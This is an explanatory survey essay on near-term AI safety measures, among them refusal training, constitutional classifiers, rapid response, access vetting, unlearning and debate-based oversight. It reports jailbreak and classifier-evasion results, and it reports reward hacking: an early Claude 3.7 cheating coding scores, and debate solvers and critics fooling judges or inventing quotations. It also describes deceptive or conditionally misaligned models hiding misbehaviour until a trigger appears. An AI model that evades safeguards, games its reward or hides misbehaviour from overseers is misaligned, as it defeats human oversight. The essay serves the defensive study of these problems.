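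Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (January 2025) is written from the perspective of an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. In Clymer's view, Magma's work might reasonably end when it hands safety research over to trustworthy AI systems, helps to bring about a long coordinated pause, or gives up its place at the frontier. Until AI significantly speeds up software research, Clymer would have Magma keep building more capable models and spend most of its safety budget on preparation, including security and getting ready to obtain useful safety research from AI. This implies that much long-horizon research can wait until AI systems can do it.

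Anthropic's "bumpers" proposal is the most explicit about what a developer gives up by planning this way. The company "largely gives up" on principled arguments that would make it highly confident of safety, in return for a process it can run soon. It trains a model and audits it with many different methods. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the company looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier point in post-training and tries again. An early version of Claude 3.7, for example, cheated on coding tasks by satisfying the scoring system instead of solving the problem, and Anthropic partly corrected this by adjusting the later training. The company releases a model once the warning signs have gone, and keeps watching for them afterwards.

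How much confidence the process does provide depends on how often training goes wrong to begin with. Imagine six tests, each of which catches half of all misaligned models independently of the others and never fails an aligned one. A misaligned model gets past all six with a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1.56%. If nine training attempts in ten produce an aligned model, the probability that the first model to pass is misaligned is

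0.1 × 0.0156 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0156) ≈ 0.2%.

If only one attempt in ten produces an aligned model, it is

0.9 × 0.0156 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0156) ≈ 12%.

The tests are equally good in both cases. A developer won't know which case it is in, but the number of failures is a clue. A model usually passes on the first attempt in the easy case and after about nine attempts in the hard one, so a long run of failures is a reason to distrust the model that finally passes.

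Real tests will do worse than these imaginary ones if a model that can fool one real test can fool several. The developer also changes its training after each failure, which may gradually select for models that evade the tests. Anthropic thinks a company with a full set of excellent tests might be able to repeat this loop thousands of times without much damage, but that with only two or three tests, a dangerous model could get through after a handful of repetitions.

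### Who will do the slow work?

Each of these plans is reasonable for a developer that expects to have little time. In his commentary on the DeepMind paper, Mowshowitz argued that if every developer reasoned this way, neglecting long-term work would be a serious mistake. Shah and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in the paper. They describe quick measures as the right focus for a frontier developer's "mainline safety approach" and say that slower bets also deserve investment. But this division of labour works only if somebody does the slower work, and they don't say who should.

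The history of interpretability suggests that it won't happen automatically. The DeepMind team argued that the field has too much curiosity-driven science because researchers are drawn to it, and that the next researcher should probably do something more practical. The team also thought that some fraction of the field should continue the ambitious work. This advice was based on the balance of the field in 2025, and the case for it weakens each time another team follows it. A year later, one of the largest groups doing the ambitious work had moved in the same direction. Two teams are not everyone, but Mowshowitz's condition is closer to being met than when he wrote.

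Commenters on the DeepMind post argued about the same point. One objected that important discoveries rarely come from asking in advance what they will be good for, a question Newton and Darwin could not have answered. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, which many researchers sincerely expect to reduce the risk a good deal.

The reply is right about most engineering, but modest improvements are enough only if the problem is moderately difficult. Anthropic says its proposal mainly targets that case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, made much the same point as a criticism. He wrote that the company looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if they are well beyond that reach. Good results on present models do little to show how difficult the problem is.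 evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### Can AI speed up the slow research?

People who favour quick measures often expect AI systems to do the slow research later. Shah and colleagues see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its main goal, and contrast this view with OpenAI's 2022 plan. Shah thought automated alignment work could largely keep pace because it is similar to capabilities research.

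That argument is much stronger for quick work than for slow work. An AI system that is good at raising a benchmark score can probably also raise a monitor's score, but agent foundations has no such score. On Lindsey's team, AI research agents have made some early progress in finding the parts of a model involved in particular alignment problems, and people can test those results too.

Formal methods are an important exception. A computer can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it, so a developer could accept a proof from an AI system it didn't trust if people had checked what the theorem stated. The science of deep learning is also fairly well suited to automation, since researchers can test its predictions by training networks. In agent foundations, a computer could check the proofs but not whether a definition of "correctable" captures what people mean by the word. Automation may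 therefore help agent foundations the least, even though its results would depend less on current training methods than those of the other fields.

Where no such check exists, the developer has to trust the system doing the research, and a misaligned model is a poor choice for aligning its successor. Anthropic describes two ways this could go wrong. The company might know it can't trust its automated researchers and lose the use of its best tools, or it might trust them while they secretly sabotaged the work. Shah and colleagues expect elevated risk during the handover, because people will have to make decisions quickly. They want efficient ways for people to verify safety research by AI systems, and formal arguments for safety to guide how far the company relies on those systems.

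AI therefore can't remove the need for quick measures. Before automated researchers can speed up the slow research, those measures have to make the first of them trustworthy, or at least keep them under close watch. Anthropic expects its checks to work for systems at about the level of human experts and to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. It hopes automated researchers will have found something stronger by then. If those researchers are much better at running experiments than at developing theory, a developer that left the theory to them will have very little else to rely on.

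## Which measures against misuse can be put in place quickly?

Quick measures are more developed for misuse than for misalignment, partly because other industries have faced similar adversaries for decades. Banks check who their customers are, and most leading companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous pathogens. Shah and colleagues borrow from both. They want several layers of protection between bad actors and a model's dangerous abilities, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next.

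Suppose a user asks a frontier model to find an unknown flaw in the software that runs a city's water pumps, and to write a program that exploits it. The user may be an extortionist, or an engineer at the water company who has to demonstrate the flaw before anyone will pay to fix it. Both could send the same request, so a safeguard that examines only the text can't tell them apart. OpenAI has said that attack and defence often involve the same work throughout cybersecurity.

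### Refusal training

The first defense against a harmful request is the model's own training. The developer includes harmful requests paired with refusals in the post-training examples, and asks raters to prefer harmless replies to harmful ones. It also has to include plenty of ordinary requests with helpful answers, since a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Adding a standing instruction to the hidden text at the start of every conversation is even quicker, but works less well.

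Shah and colleagues cite research suggesting that refusal training changes a model only superficially, leaving its underlying abilities in place and mostly affecting the first few words of a reply. People have found many jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its refusals. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that defeat the model, train it to handle them correctly, and repeat. This helps, but it may never be enough. Image recognition researchers have worked on the equivalent problem for a decade and written more than 9,000 papers about it, yet anyone with full access to an image classifier can still easily find pictures that fool it.

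Refusals have nevertheless improved a good deal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

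But an attacker can try more than once. If ten different attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. The developer also needs a way to catch the attempts that succeed and notice the ones that fail.

### Classifiers on requests and replies

A misuse classifier is a separate program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. An input classifier checks the request. An output classifier checks the reply while the model is still producing it, and can stop the reply partway. The developer sets the threshold score at which the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users.

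When a classifier flags a request, the system can respond without ending the conversation. It can insert a reminder that the model should probably refuse, or pass the request to a weaker model that couldn't do much damage. Shah and colleagues point out that a reminder does less harm when the alarm is false. Classifiers also suit an anytime plan because a developer can retrain or adjust them without changing the main model.

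*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, which starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Language models use the list to write large numbers of example requests and replies, and the developer trains one classifier for inputs and one for outputs on these examples. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new examples.

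Anthropic first offered outsiders money to attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the questions in a subject. Such a strategy is especially dangerous because somebody building a weapon needs many answers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

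The company then tested a more practical version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Anthropic (2025) reported that 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. The classifiers wrongly refused an extra 0.38% of requests and raised computing costs by 23.7%, which is a lot for a company serving millions of people. Anthropic acknowledged that someone did find a universal jailbreak in a later bounty programme.

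### The second generation

For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first had people attack the 2025 design again. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if, on more than five questions, it produced answers that scored at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's. Participants found 13 such flaws. Four worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

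Some of the weaknesses arose because the 2025 system judged replies separately from the requests they answered. The researchers replaced that system with an exchange classifier, which checks each part of a reply together with the conversation before it. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the two older classifiers. To save money, the researchers built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much as the better one and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore costs about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) as much as running the better classifier on everything.

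| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |

The newer systems look about twice as strong, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the 2025 design, it would have two or fewer of the first 15 flaws in the table about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and the rewards and questions changed for the cascade.

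The final version adds a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the main model has already computed. With *a* again standing for the model's internal state, the simplest probe calculates

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe takes almost no extra computing and screens every exchange. A combination of a probe and a language-model classifier then re-examines the suspicious ones.

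Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on this version, and none found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. When Anthropic ran the system silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The system uses a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1%, which fits the other figures (23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 is about 0.9%).

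This measure has the best public evidence of any measure against misuse. But Anthropic ran the tests on its own product, and bounty hunters may not be the most dangerous attackers. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Even a successful attack may leave the attacker with a worse model. Two attacks of the kind that worked on the 2025 design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. But the large difference between these scores suggested to the researchers that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

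### Rapid response

If some attacks will always get through, a developer can try to make each one work only briefly. *Rapid Response* (November 2024) tested this idea by giving a defender a few examples of each jailbreak strategy, having a language model write many variations on them, and retraining an input classifier on those variations. With a single example of each strategy, the best method cut the success rate of similar attempts by a factor of more than 240, and that of less familiar variants by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly.

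In the study, the defender already had an example of the attack. In practice, the developer first has to discover the attack, and a careful attacker won't publish the method. Rapid response is therefore a better defence against fraud, which is profitable only if a criminal can repeat it many times, than against a weapon whose design an attacker needs to obtain only once.

OpenAI now runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. It also retests each new model against the jailbreaks it has already found, and uses automated attackers to look for more. *Path to Astra* gives no figures for how long a newly discovered jailbreak keeps working. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that some weaknesses can't be fixed quickly. One classifier judged replies without the requests they answered, so it lacked information that more training examples would not have supplied. The researchers had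 to change the design, which takes longer than retraining.

### Watching accounts

If the water-pump request gets past the model and the classifiers, the developer can still look at the account that sent it. Its owner may have sent forty similar requests that week, or suddenly begun using the model far more than usual. Shah and colleagues list a user's past conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user as possible evidence. Some of this checking can happen after the model replies, which is too late to stop that reply but may stop the rest of the user's project.

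A single flag is weak evidence that a user is malicious. If one request in a million were a real attempt to cause severe harm, and a classifier caught every such request while flagging 0.05% of all traffic, it would flag 500 requests per million, 499 of them falsely. A company that closed accounts after a single flag would mostly punish innocent people, so it has to look for patterns or have a person review the case. Human reviewers are slow, and some users will object to strangers reading their conversations.

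A person misusing an AI model can evade monitoring by spreading a project over many conversations that look harmless one at a time. Some bank customers did something similar when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. They split their payments to stay below the limit, and legislators made the splitting a crime. To catch such projects, OpenAI has given its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it has flagged, so it doesn't have to choose between giving them full access and banning them.

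### Vetted access and restricted release

A developer could also find out who users are before they make requests. This is the only layer so far with much chance of distinguishing the water company's engineer from the extortionist. The engineer could show identification and explain what her work is for, and the developer could later check whether her requests matched her explanation. Banks do something similar under "know your customer" rules.

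The simplest measure is to withhold the whole model from the public. In 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited release to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. A company can restrict a release immediately because it doesn't have to invent anything first. But the restriction also keeps the model from people who want it for translation or medical research.

Alternatively, a developer can release the model widely and restrict only its dangerous abilities. Shah and colleagues suggest a permission check that appears when somebody tries to use such an ability, so most people would never see it. OpenAI has built something similar. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August 2026 that the company had added two tiers of access for security work, Blue and Red, and a model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to approved users.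 When OpenAI released Astra to the public in September, it reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow.

Restricting one ability lets the public use the rest of the model, but it gives less protection than withholding the whole model. The public model still has the ability, so the restriction depends on refusals and classifiers to keep unapproved users from reaching it. Someone who jailbreaks those can use the ability without being vetted. Withholding the whole model from unapproved users avoids that weakness, although an approved user could still turn out to be dishonest or have an account stolen.

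Vetting also tends to favour large, established organisations. The engineer at the water company can probably prove who she is, but a volunteer who maintains free software may find it harder, even when many companies depend on that software being secure. OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

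### Protecting the weights

None of these layers stops someone who steals the weights. The usual protections against theft are to give staff only the access they need for only as long as they need it, to require physical security keys, and to watch for unusual data transfers.

Shah and colleagues would eventually like to keep the weights encrypted even while a computer is using them. Some processors can already create a protected area called a hardware enclave. The chip holds an encryption key that nobody can read out, decrypts the weights inside the enclave, and encrypts whatever leaves it. An intruder who took over the rest of the server would find only scrambled numbers in its memory. Running a finished model this way is relatively practical, but training one is harder because engineers need to inspect the network constantly to find out what has gone wrong.

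A thief can ask a model enough questions to train an imitation on its answers, and so may not need to break in. The model's refusals may keep its most dangerous abilities out of the copy, but Shah and colleagues treat that only as a possibility.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption for Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. OpenAI also announced in November that outside researchers would use its own models to attack its defences. These are sensible steps, but the overview gives no results for attempted thefts, so outsiders know much less about how well the protections against theft work than they do about classifiers. A theft is also worse than a jailbreak, because a developer can patch a jailbreak but can't take back a stolen copy of the weights.

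### Why unlearning has been hard

It would be much simpler if the model couldn't help with the attack in the first place, which is the aim of unlearning. A strict test of unlearning is that restoring a deleted ability should take about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it. A thief would gain little from the weights of a model that passed this test. Shah and colleagues report that researchers dispute whether any existing method truly removes knowledge. A modest amount of further training can bring back supposedly deleted abilities, and so can compressing the model to save memory.

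Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is difficult partly because the same weights contribute to many skills. A model's knowledge about attacking pumps, for example, overlaps with its knowledge about programming and repairing them. If the developer changes the weights too much, the model gets worse at useful work, but if the changes are too small, the knowledge remains and the model only stops showing it. Tests can't easily distinguish a model that has lost an ability from one that has stopped using it.

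The developer could instead remove dangerous documents before pretraining, so that the model never learns from them. This requires judging every document in an enormous collection, and some will be misjudged. A newer technique called gradient routing is designed to tolerate such errors. During training, it steers what the network learns from dangerous documents into one part of the network, which the developer later deletes. What the network learns from dangerous documents mislabelled as harmless may end up in the same part. The technique beat data filtering in simple experiments with imperfect labels, but Shah and colleagues did not know whether it would make a large model worse in general.

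Both methods also take effect at the start of pretraining, so they can't help with a model that already exists. Partial suppression still has some value when people can reach a model only through the developer's servers, because they can't retrain it to undo the suppression. But it doesn't solve the engineer's problem, and neither would completely removing the ability to find flaws, because she needs a model that can find them.

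### Do the layers fail together?

If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the layers all fail on the same attacks, the probability is 10%, which is 100 times higher, because the second and third layers add nothing.

Differences in skill among attackers can raise the share of attacks that get past every layer, even if the layers have no flaw in common. Suppose one attack in twenty comes from an expert who beats each layer 80% of the time, and the other attacks beat each layer about 6.3% of the time. Each layer still lets through 10% of attacks overall. But the experts get past all three layers 51% of the time (0.8³), so 2.6% of all attacks succeed, 26 times the 0.1% expected if the layers were independent. Almost all the successful attacks come from experts, the people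 a developer should worry about most.

Some evidence from real systems is more encouraging. In Anthropic's 2025 test, 86% of attacks got past the model alone and 4.4% got past the model and classifiers together, so only about one in twenty of the attacks that got past refusal training also got past the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and language-model classifiers seem to detect different signs of harm, so combining them works better than using either alone. Shah and colleagues describe the failures of different monitoring methods as "somewhat decorrelated", but note that research on combining them had not measured the benefit.

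However, the 2025 test used a fixed set of attempts, while a human attacker changes tactics after each failure and needs only one approach that beats the whole system. The layers may also share blind spots if a developer builds its classifiers from the same family of models as the model they protect, or trains them on examples from a single list. Failures of refusals and classifiers are probably closer to independent for casual misuse, but against a skilled and patient attacker it seems safer to assume that the two will often fail together and to count them as little more than one layer.

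Identity checks should add more protection, because a clever prompt won't get someone past a check of their passport or their job at a water company. Anyone who steals a copy of the model's weights can bypass all of these safeguards.

Counting the two stages of Anthropic's cascade as two barriers would also be misleading, because the system refuses a request only if both stages flag it. An attack gets through if it fools either one. If the first stage missed 2% of attacks and the second missed 10% of the rest, the cascade would miss 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or 11.8%. The second stage is there to reduce cost and false alarms, which is why Anthropic set the first stage to flag nearly all the attacks in its internal test sets.

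### Help for defenders

The last layer is meant to make the attack fail even if the extortionist gets help. If the water company has already found and fixed the flaw, the program that exploits it won't work. Shah and colleagues call this societal readiness. Their examples include using AI to patch critical infrastructure rapidly, improving the software that detects intruders, and looking for new pathogens by searching wastewater for genetic sequences that become more common at an accelerating rate.

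Developers can offer this help quickly because it uses the same abilities they are trying to restrict. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on the day it released Astra, commits $1 billion to subsidised access to its security models, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. The sum is large, but it measures effort rather than how many flaws anyone has fixed.

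Once a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it on every affected machine. AI can speed up the first two steps much more easily than the third. For example, a water company may be able to shut down its pumps only a few times a year, and may run equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists. Publishing a fix can also help attackers for a while, because they can study it to find the flaw in machines that don't have the fix yet.

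### Less protected models

Even if all these layers work, a determined attacker can turn to a less protected model, most obviously an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. The best of these trail the frontier by some months. Samuel Albanie noted in his interview with Filan that if people discover a dangerous use for an open model, nobody can shut off access. He added that society might still judge openness worth that risk.

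The safeguards on a closed model keep a particular ability out of general reach only until open models catch up. If open models were eight months behind, for example, an ability that first appeared in a closed model in January would be available to everyone by September, however good that company's classifiers were. The safeguards would still restrict access to abilities the closed model had gained since, which may be considerably more dangerous. The delay is also uncertain for any particular danger, because a model that is eight months behind on general tests might be closer in hacking or further behind in biology.

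Attackers need expensive hardware to run the largest open-weight models, and renting it leaves records with another company. But these obstacles mostly stop amateurs. A criminal group or a government could afford the hardware, and those attackers are also the most likely to get past a closed model's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. On this view, restricted release and help for defenders belong together, because restriction delays attackers and the benefit of that delay depends on what defenders do with it. If a water company gets a vetted model in January and repairs its software by June, it is ready when attackers get similar abilities in September, but if the repairs take two years, the restriction has only postponed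 the danger.

The same approach is less promising for biology, where Shah and colleagues consider defence especially difficult. A software fix can be copied to a million machines, but nobody can vaccinate a million people against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Eight months would be enough to expand wastewater monitoring in some cities, but rarely enough to develop a new vaccine, test it and give it to most of the world.

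## Which training methods against misalignment fit the present pipeline?

Most of the measures against misuse rely on the model doing what its developer trained it to do. A model with a secret goal could refuse to help the extortionist and still be dangerous. Developers try to prevent this mainly in post-training, by rewarding good outputs, and Shah and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. A rater can mistakenly reward a bad output, and the model then learns to produce more like it. Or the rewards can all be correct but the training covers too few situations, so the model learns a goal that fits those situations but leads to bad behavior in others.

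In DeepMind's sequence of measures, the developer first improves its judgement of the model's behaviour, then trains the model on that judgement, and then looks for situations that the training did not reach. The second step needs the least invention, because developers already train a "reward model" to imitate expensive human ratings cheaply, or give a language model written principles and let it do the rating. Written corrections could make this training more efficient, since they convey more information than a choice between two answers, which conveys at most one bit however long the rater thought about it. But a more efficient method also teaches the model the rater's errors more efficiently, which is why improving the judgement comes first.

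### How a debate works

Amplified oversight aims to produce the judgement a person would reach if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. DeepMind has focused on one form, debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a judge.

Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract thousands of pages long. Suppose a model drafts one for building a hospital. A clause on page 1,840 excuses the builder from paying for delays that its suppliers cause, and a definition on page 900 counts the builder's own subsidiaries as suppliers. The builder could therefore delay the work through a subsidiary and pay nothing. A lawyer might spend weeks on the contract and still miss the connection. A second copy of the model, rewarded for getting the draft rejected, quotes the two passages side by side. The judge then has to read only a few lines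 and decide whether they defeat the client's purpose. If the judge sides with the second copy, the first loses reward, and training makes it less likely to write such clauses.

In theory, a judge can settle much larger questions this way than by working alone. If a claim rests on ten others, each of those on ten more, and so on, the fourth level has 10,000 claims. The debaters choose which claim to dispute at each level, so the judge follows a single path of four steps. A dishonest debater must be ready to defend whichever path its opponent picks.

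This works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one, and researchers have found two ways for a liar to gain an advantage. The first is to call a statement true in one line of argument and false in another. The opponent can prevent this by putting the question to a copy of the debater that has no memory of the current argument, and holding the debater to the copy's answer. The second, which is harder to prevent, is to make a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. If one of 100 steps is false, an honest critic who has to name it can only guess, and will be right 1% of the time. Theorists are still looking for rules that deal with such "obfuscated arguments".

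### Do debates improve judgements?

In many early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Debate often helped in these experiments, but this was partly because the debaters could quote the hidden text. When judges could see everything, the benefit mostly disappeared.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a model argues for its answer without a critic. In the debates, a strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Debate raised the judges' macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and had no effect in the other two. Where debate helped, judges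 accepted fewer wrong answers, which matters for training because a model learns from every wrong answer that earns a reward.

In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges stopped checking for themselves. In one of these pairs, the judge worked through the problem in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both problems before relying on debate. The developer could also save money by stopping after the critic's first statement, which produced nearly all of the benefit, since further rounds added nothing.

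People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts and AI judges to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They arranged the human groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

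| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one-sided consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with confidence-weighted or similar group voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for people is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and part of the rise may be due to that group's unusually low start. The AI judges started much higher and had less room to improve, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Still, Carro and colleagues found no comparable benefit for AI judges in most settings, and a company that trains models on millions of examples can't have a person judge each one.

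Weak judges may do better if the two models cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step. With one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did 2.8% and 3.7% worse for two stronger ones.

### Training a model by debate

Better verdicts are useful only if a model trained on them behaves better. The most direct test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), in which a DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers kept for measuring the results. The solver's reward was the share *r* of the judge's votes that went to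 its solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, a form of reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward). By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

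The stability matters more than the small improvement of two percentage points. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so it doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. In preliminary runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but could also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, though it had made no difference with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues think that without restrictions such as the word limit, hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training. They tested debate training only on questions with clearly right or wrong answers. A plausible bad argument may be much harder to recognise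 when there is no answer key, as with a hospital contract.

### Does debate assume an aligned model?

Some people have objected that amplified oversight assumes the alignment it is supposed to produce. A misaligned critic model might not point out the flaw in the contract, and a misaligned judge model might not penalize it.

Defenders of debate argue, with good reason, that the debaters need only be capable and respond to reward, because the rules are meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The theorems behind debate make assumptions about the debaters' abilities rather than their goals, although training may not find the strategy the theorems describe. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. But incentives also overrode a good instruction,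 as the critic learned to find fault with nearly everything despite being told to confirm correct solutions. None of this shows what would happen with a model that had a lasting goal of its own and understood how training would change it.

The answer is weaker for the judge, which does have to aim at the truth. A human judge may be acceptable, but people are too slow to judge everything. Shah and colleagues suggest using the previous generation of AI, which the developer has already aligned. Critics reply that no existing model is fully aligned, so each generation might inherit the flaws of the last. Alignment could also improve with each generation, because a stronger model can find more of the situations in which its successor would misbehave.

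A developer can at least test the judge with realistic invented examples of bad behaviour. A judge can protect a misaligned model only by overlooking its misconduct almost every time. If it overlooked each case with a probability of 90%, the chance of it overlooking 20 independent cases in a row would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The test fails if the judge can tell the invented cases from real ones.

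### Finding the situations that training missed

If a model behaves badly on one input in a million, a developer who tests it on 100,000 random inputs has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing any failure. A popular service would still receive such inputs daily. Robust training therefore means searching for the dangerous inputs and training the model on them.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that such a failure can be hard to detect. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model then answered ordinary questions without any sign of misalignment. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. They also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful,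 harmless conversation. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

The adversarial training that developers already use against jailbreaks can also search for such cases. Because human judgements are expensive, active learning selects which outputs people should review. A less expensive AI judge rates most outputs and passes on those where it is uncertain or a mistake would be serious. This requires accurate estimates of the judge's uncertainty, and language models are unreliable at reporting their own.

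Training can also continue after release, using failures that appear in real use. New training may damage older skills, so Shah and colleagues suggest that redoing post-training from the pretrained model, or training the finished model a little further, may be enough. They also want a way to patch a single fault at very short notice and predict what else the patch might break, but nobody has a dependable method.

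A deceptive model could wait to misbehave until it sees an input that no tester can produce. For example, it might wait for the factors of an enormous number that nobody has managed to factor, since seeing them would prove that the world had changed since its training. Researchers could try altering the model's internal state to imitate the belief that it had seen the factors, then training it to behave well in that state. But they would have to avoid accidentally making it believe that its developer wanted the bad action.

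When bad behaviour disappears during training, the model may have stopped it or learned to hide it from the judge used in training. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend checking the finished model with techniques that were not used to train it.

### Accepting a less capable design

Some choices make an AI system safer but slower, less autonomous or less skilled. The simplest is to train an agent to ask before it does something expensive or irreversible, such as deleting a company's records. Developers can do this with ordinary post-training examples. At present this barely reduces an agent's usefulness, because agents make enough mistakes that users want to be asked anyway. As agents become more reliable, users will find the questions more of a nuisance, and developers will face commercial pressure to drop them just when a misaligned agent could do more damage. A developer could also confine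 an agent to narrow tasks and a fixed set of tools, much as a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination and can tell it to stop.

Other designs limit how hard the system searches for a high score. Imagine 1,000 possible plans, one of which exploits a mistake in the scoring and therefore scores highest. A system that always takes the best-scoring plan will choose the exploit. A "quantilizer" that chooses at random from the top 10% will choose it only one time in a hundred, but it will also usually pass over the best legitimate plan. Shah and colleagues don't expect the method's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

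They are more hopeful about myopic training, which limits how far ahead an agent is rewarded for planning. An agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program can learn to write easy tests if its reward depends on passing them. Under myopic training, an overseer instead rewards the tests for how useful they look when the agent writes them, whatever the later result. The agent then gains nothing by planning to cheat, even if the overseer would never have noticed. But it may also miss good strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. In 2025 this was the only one of the optimisation limits that researchers had tested on frontier systems.

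Shah and colleagues also suggest removing some of the text that predicts AI will turn against people from the training data, in case models learn to behave as the text describes. Like filtering out dangerous knowledge, this can't help a model that is already trained. It could also make the model worse at helping with safety research.

### Anti-scheming training

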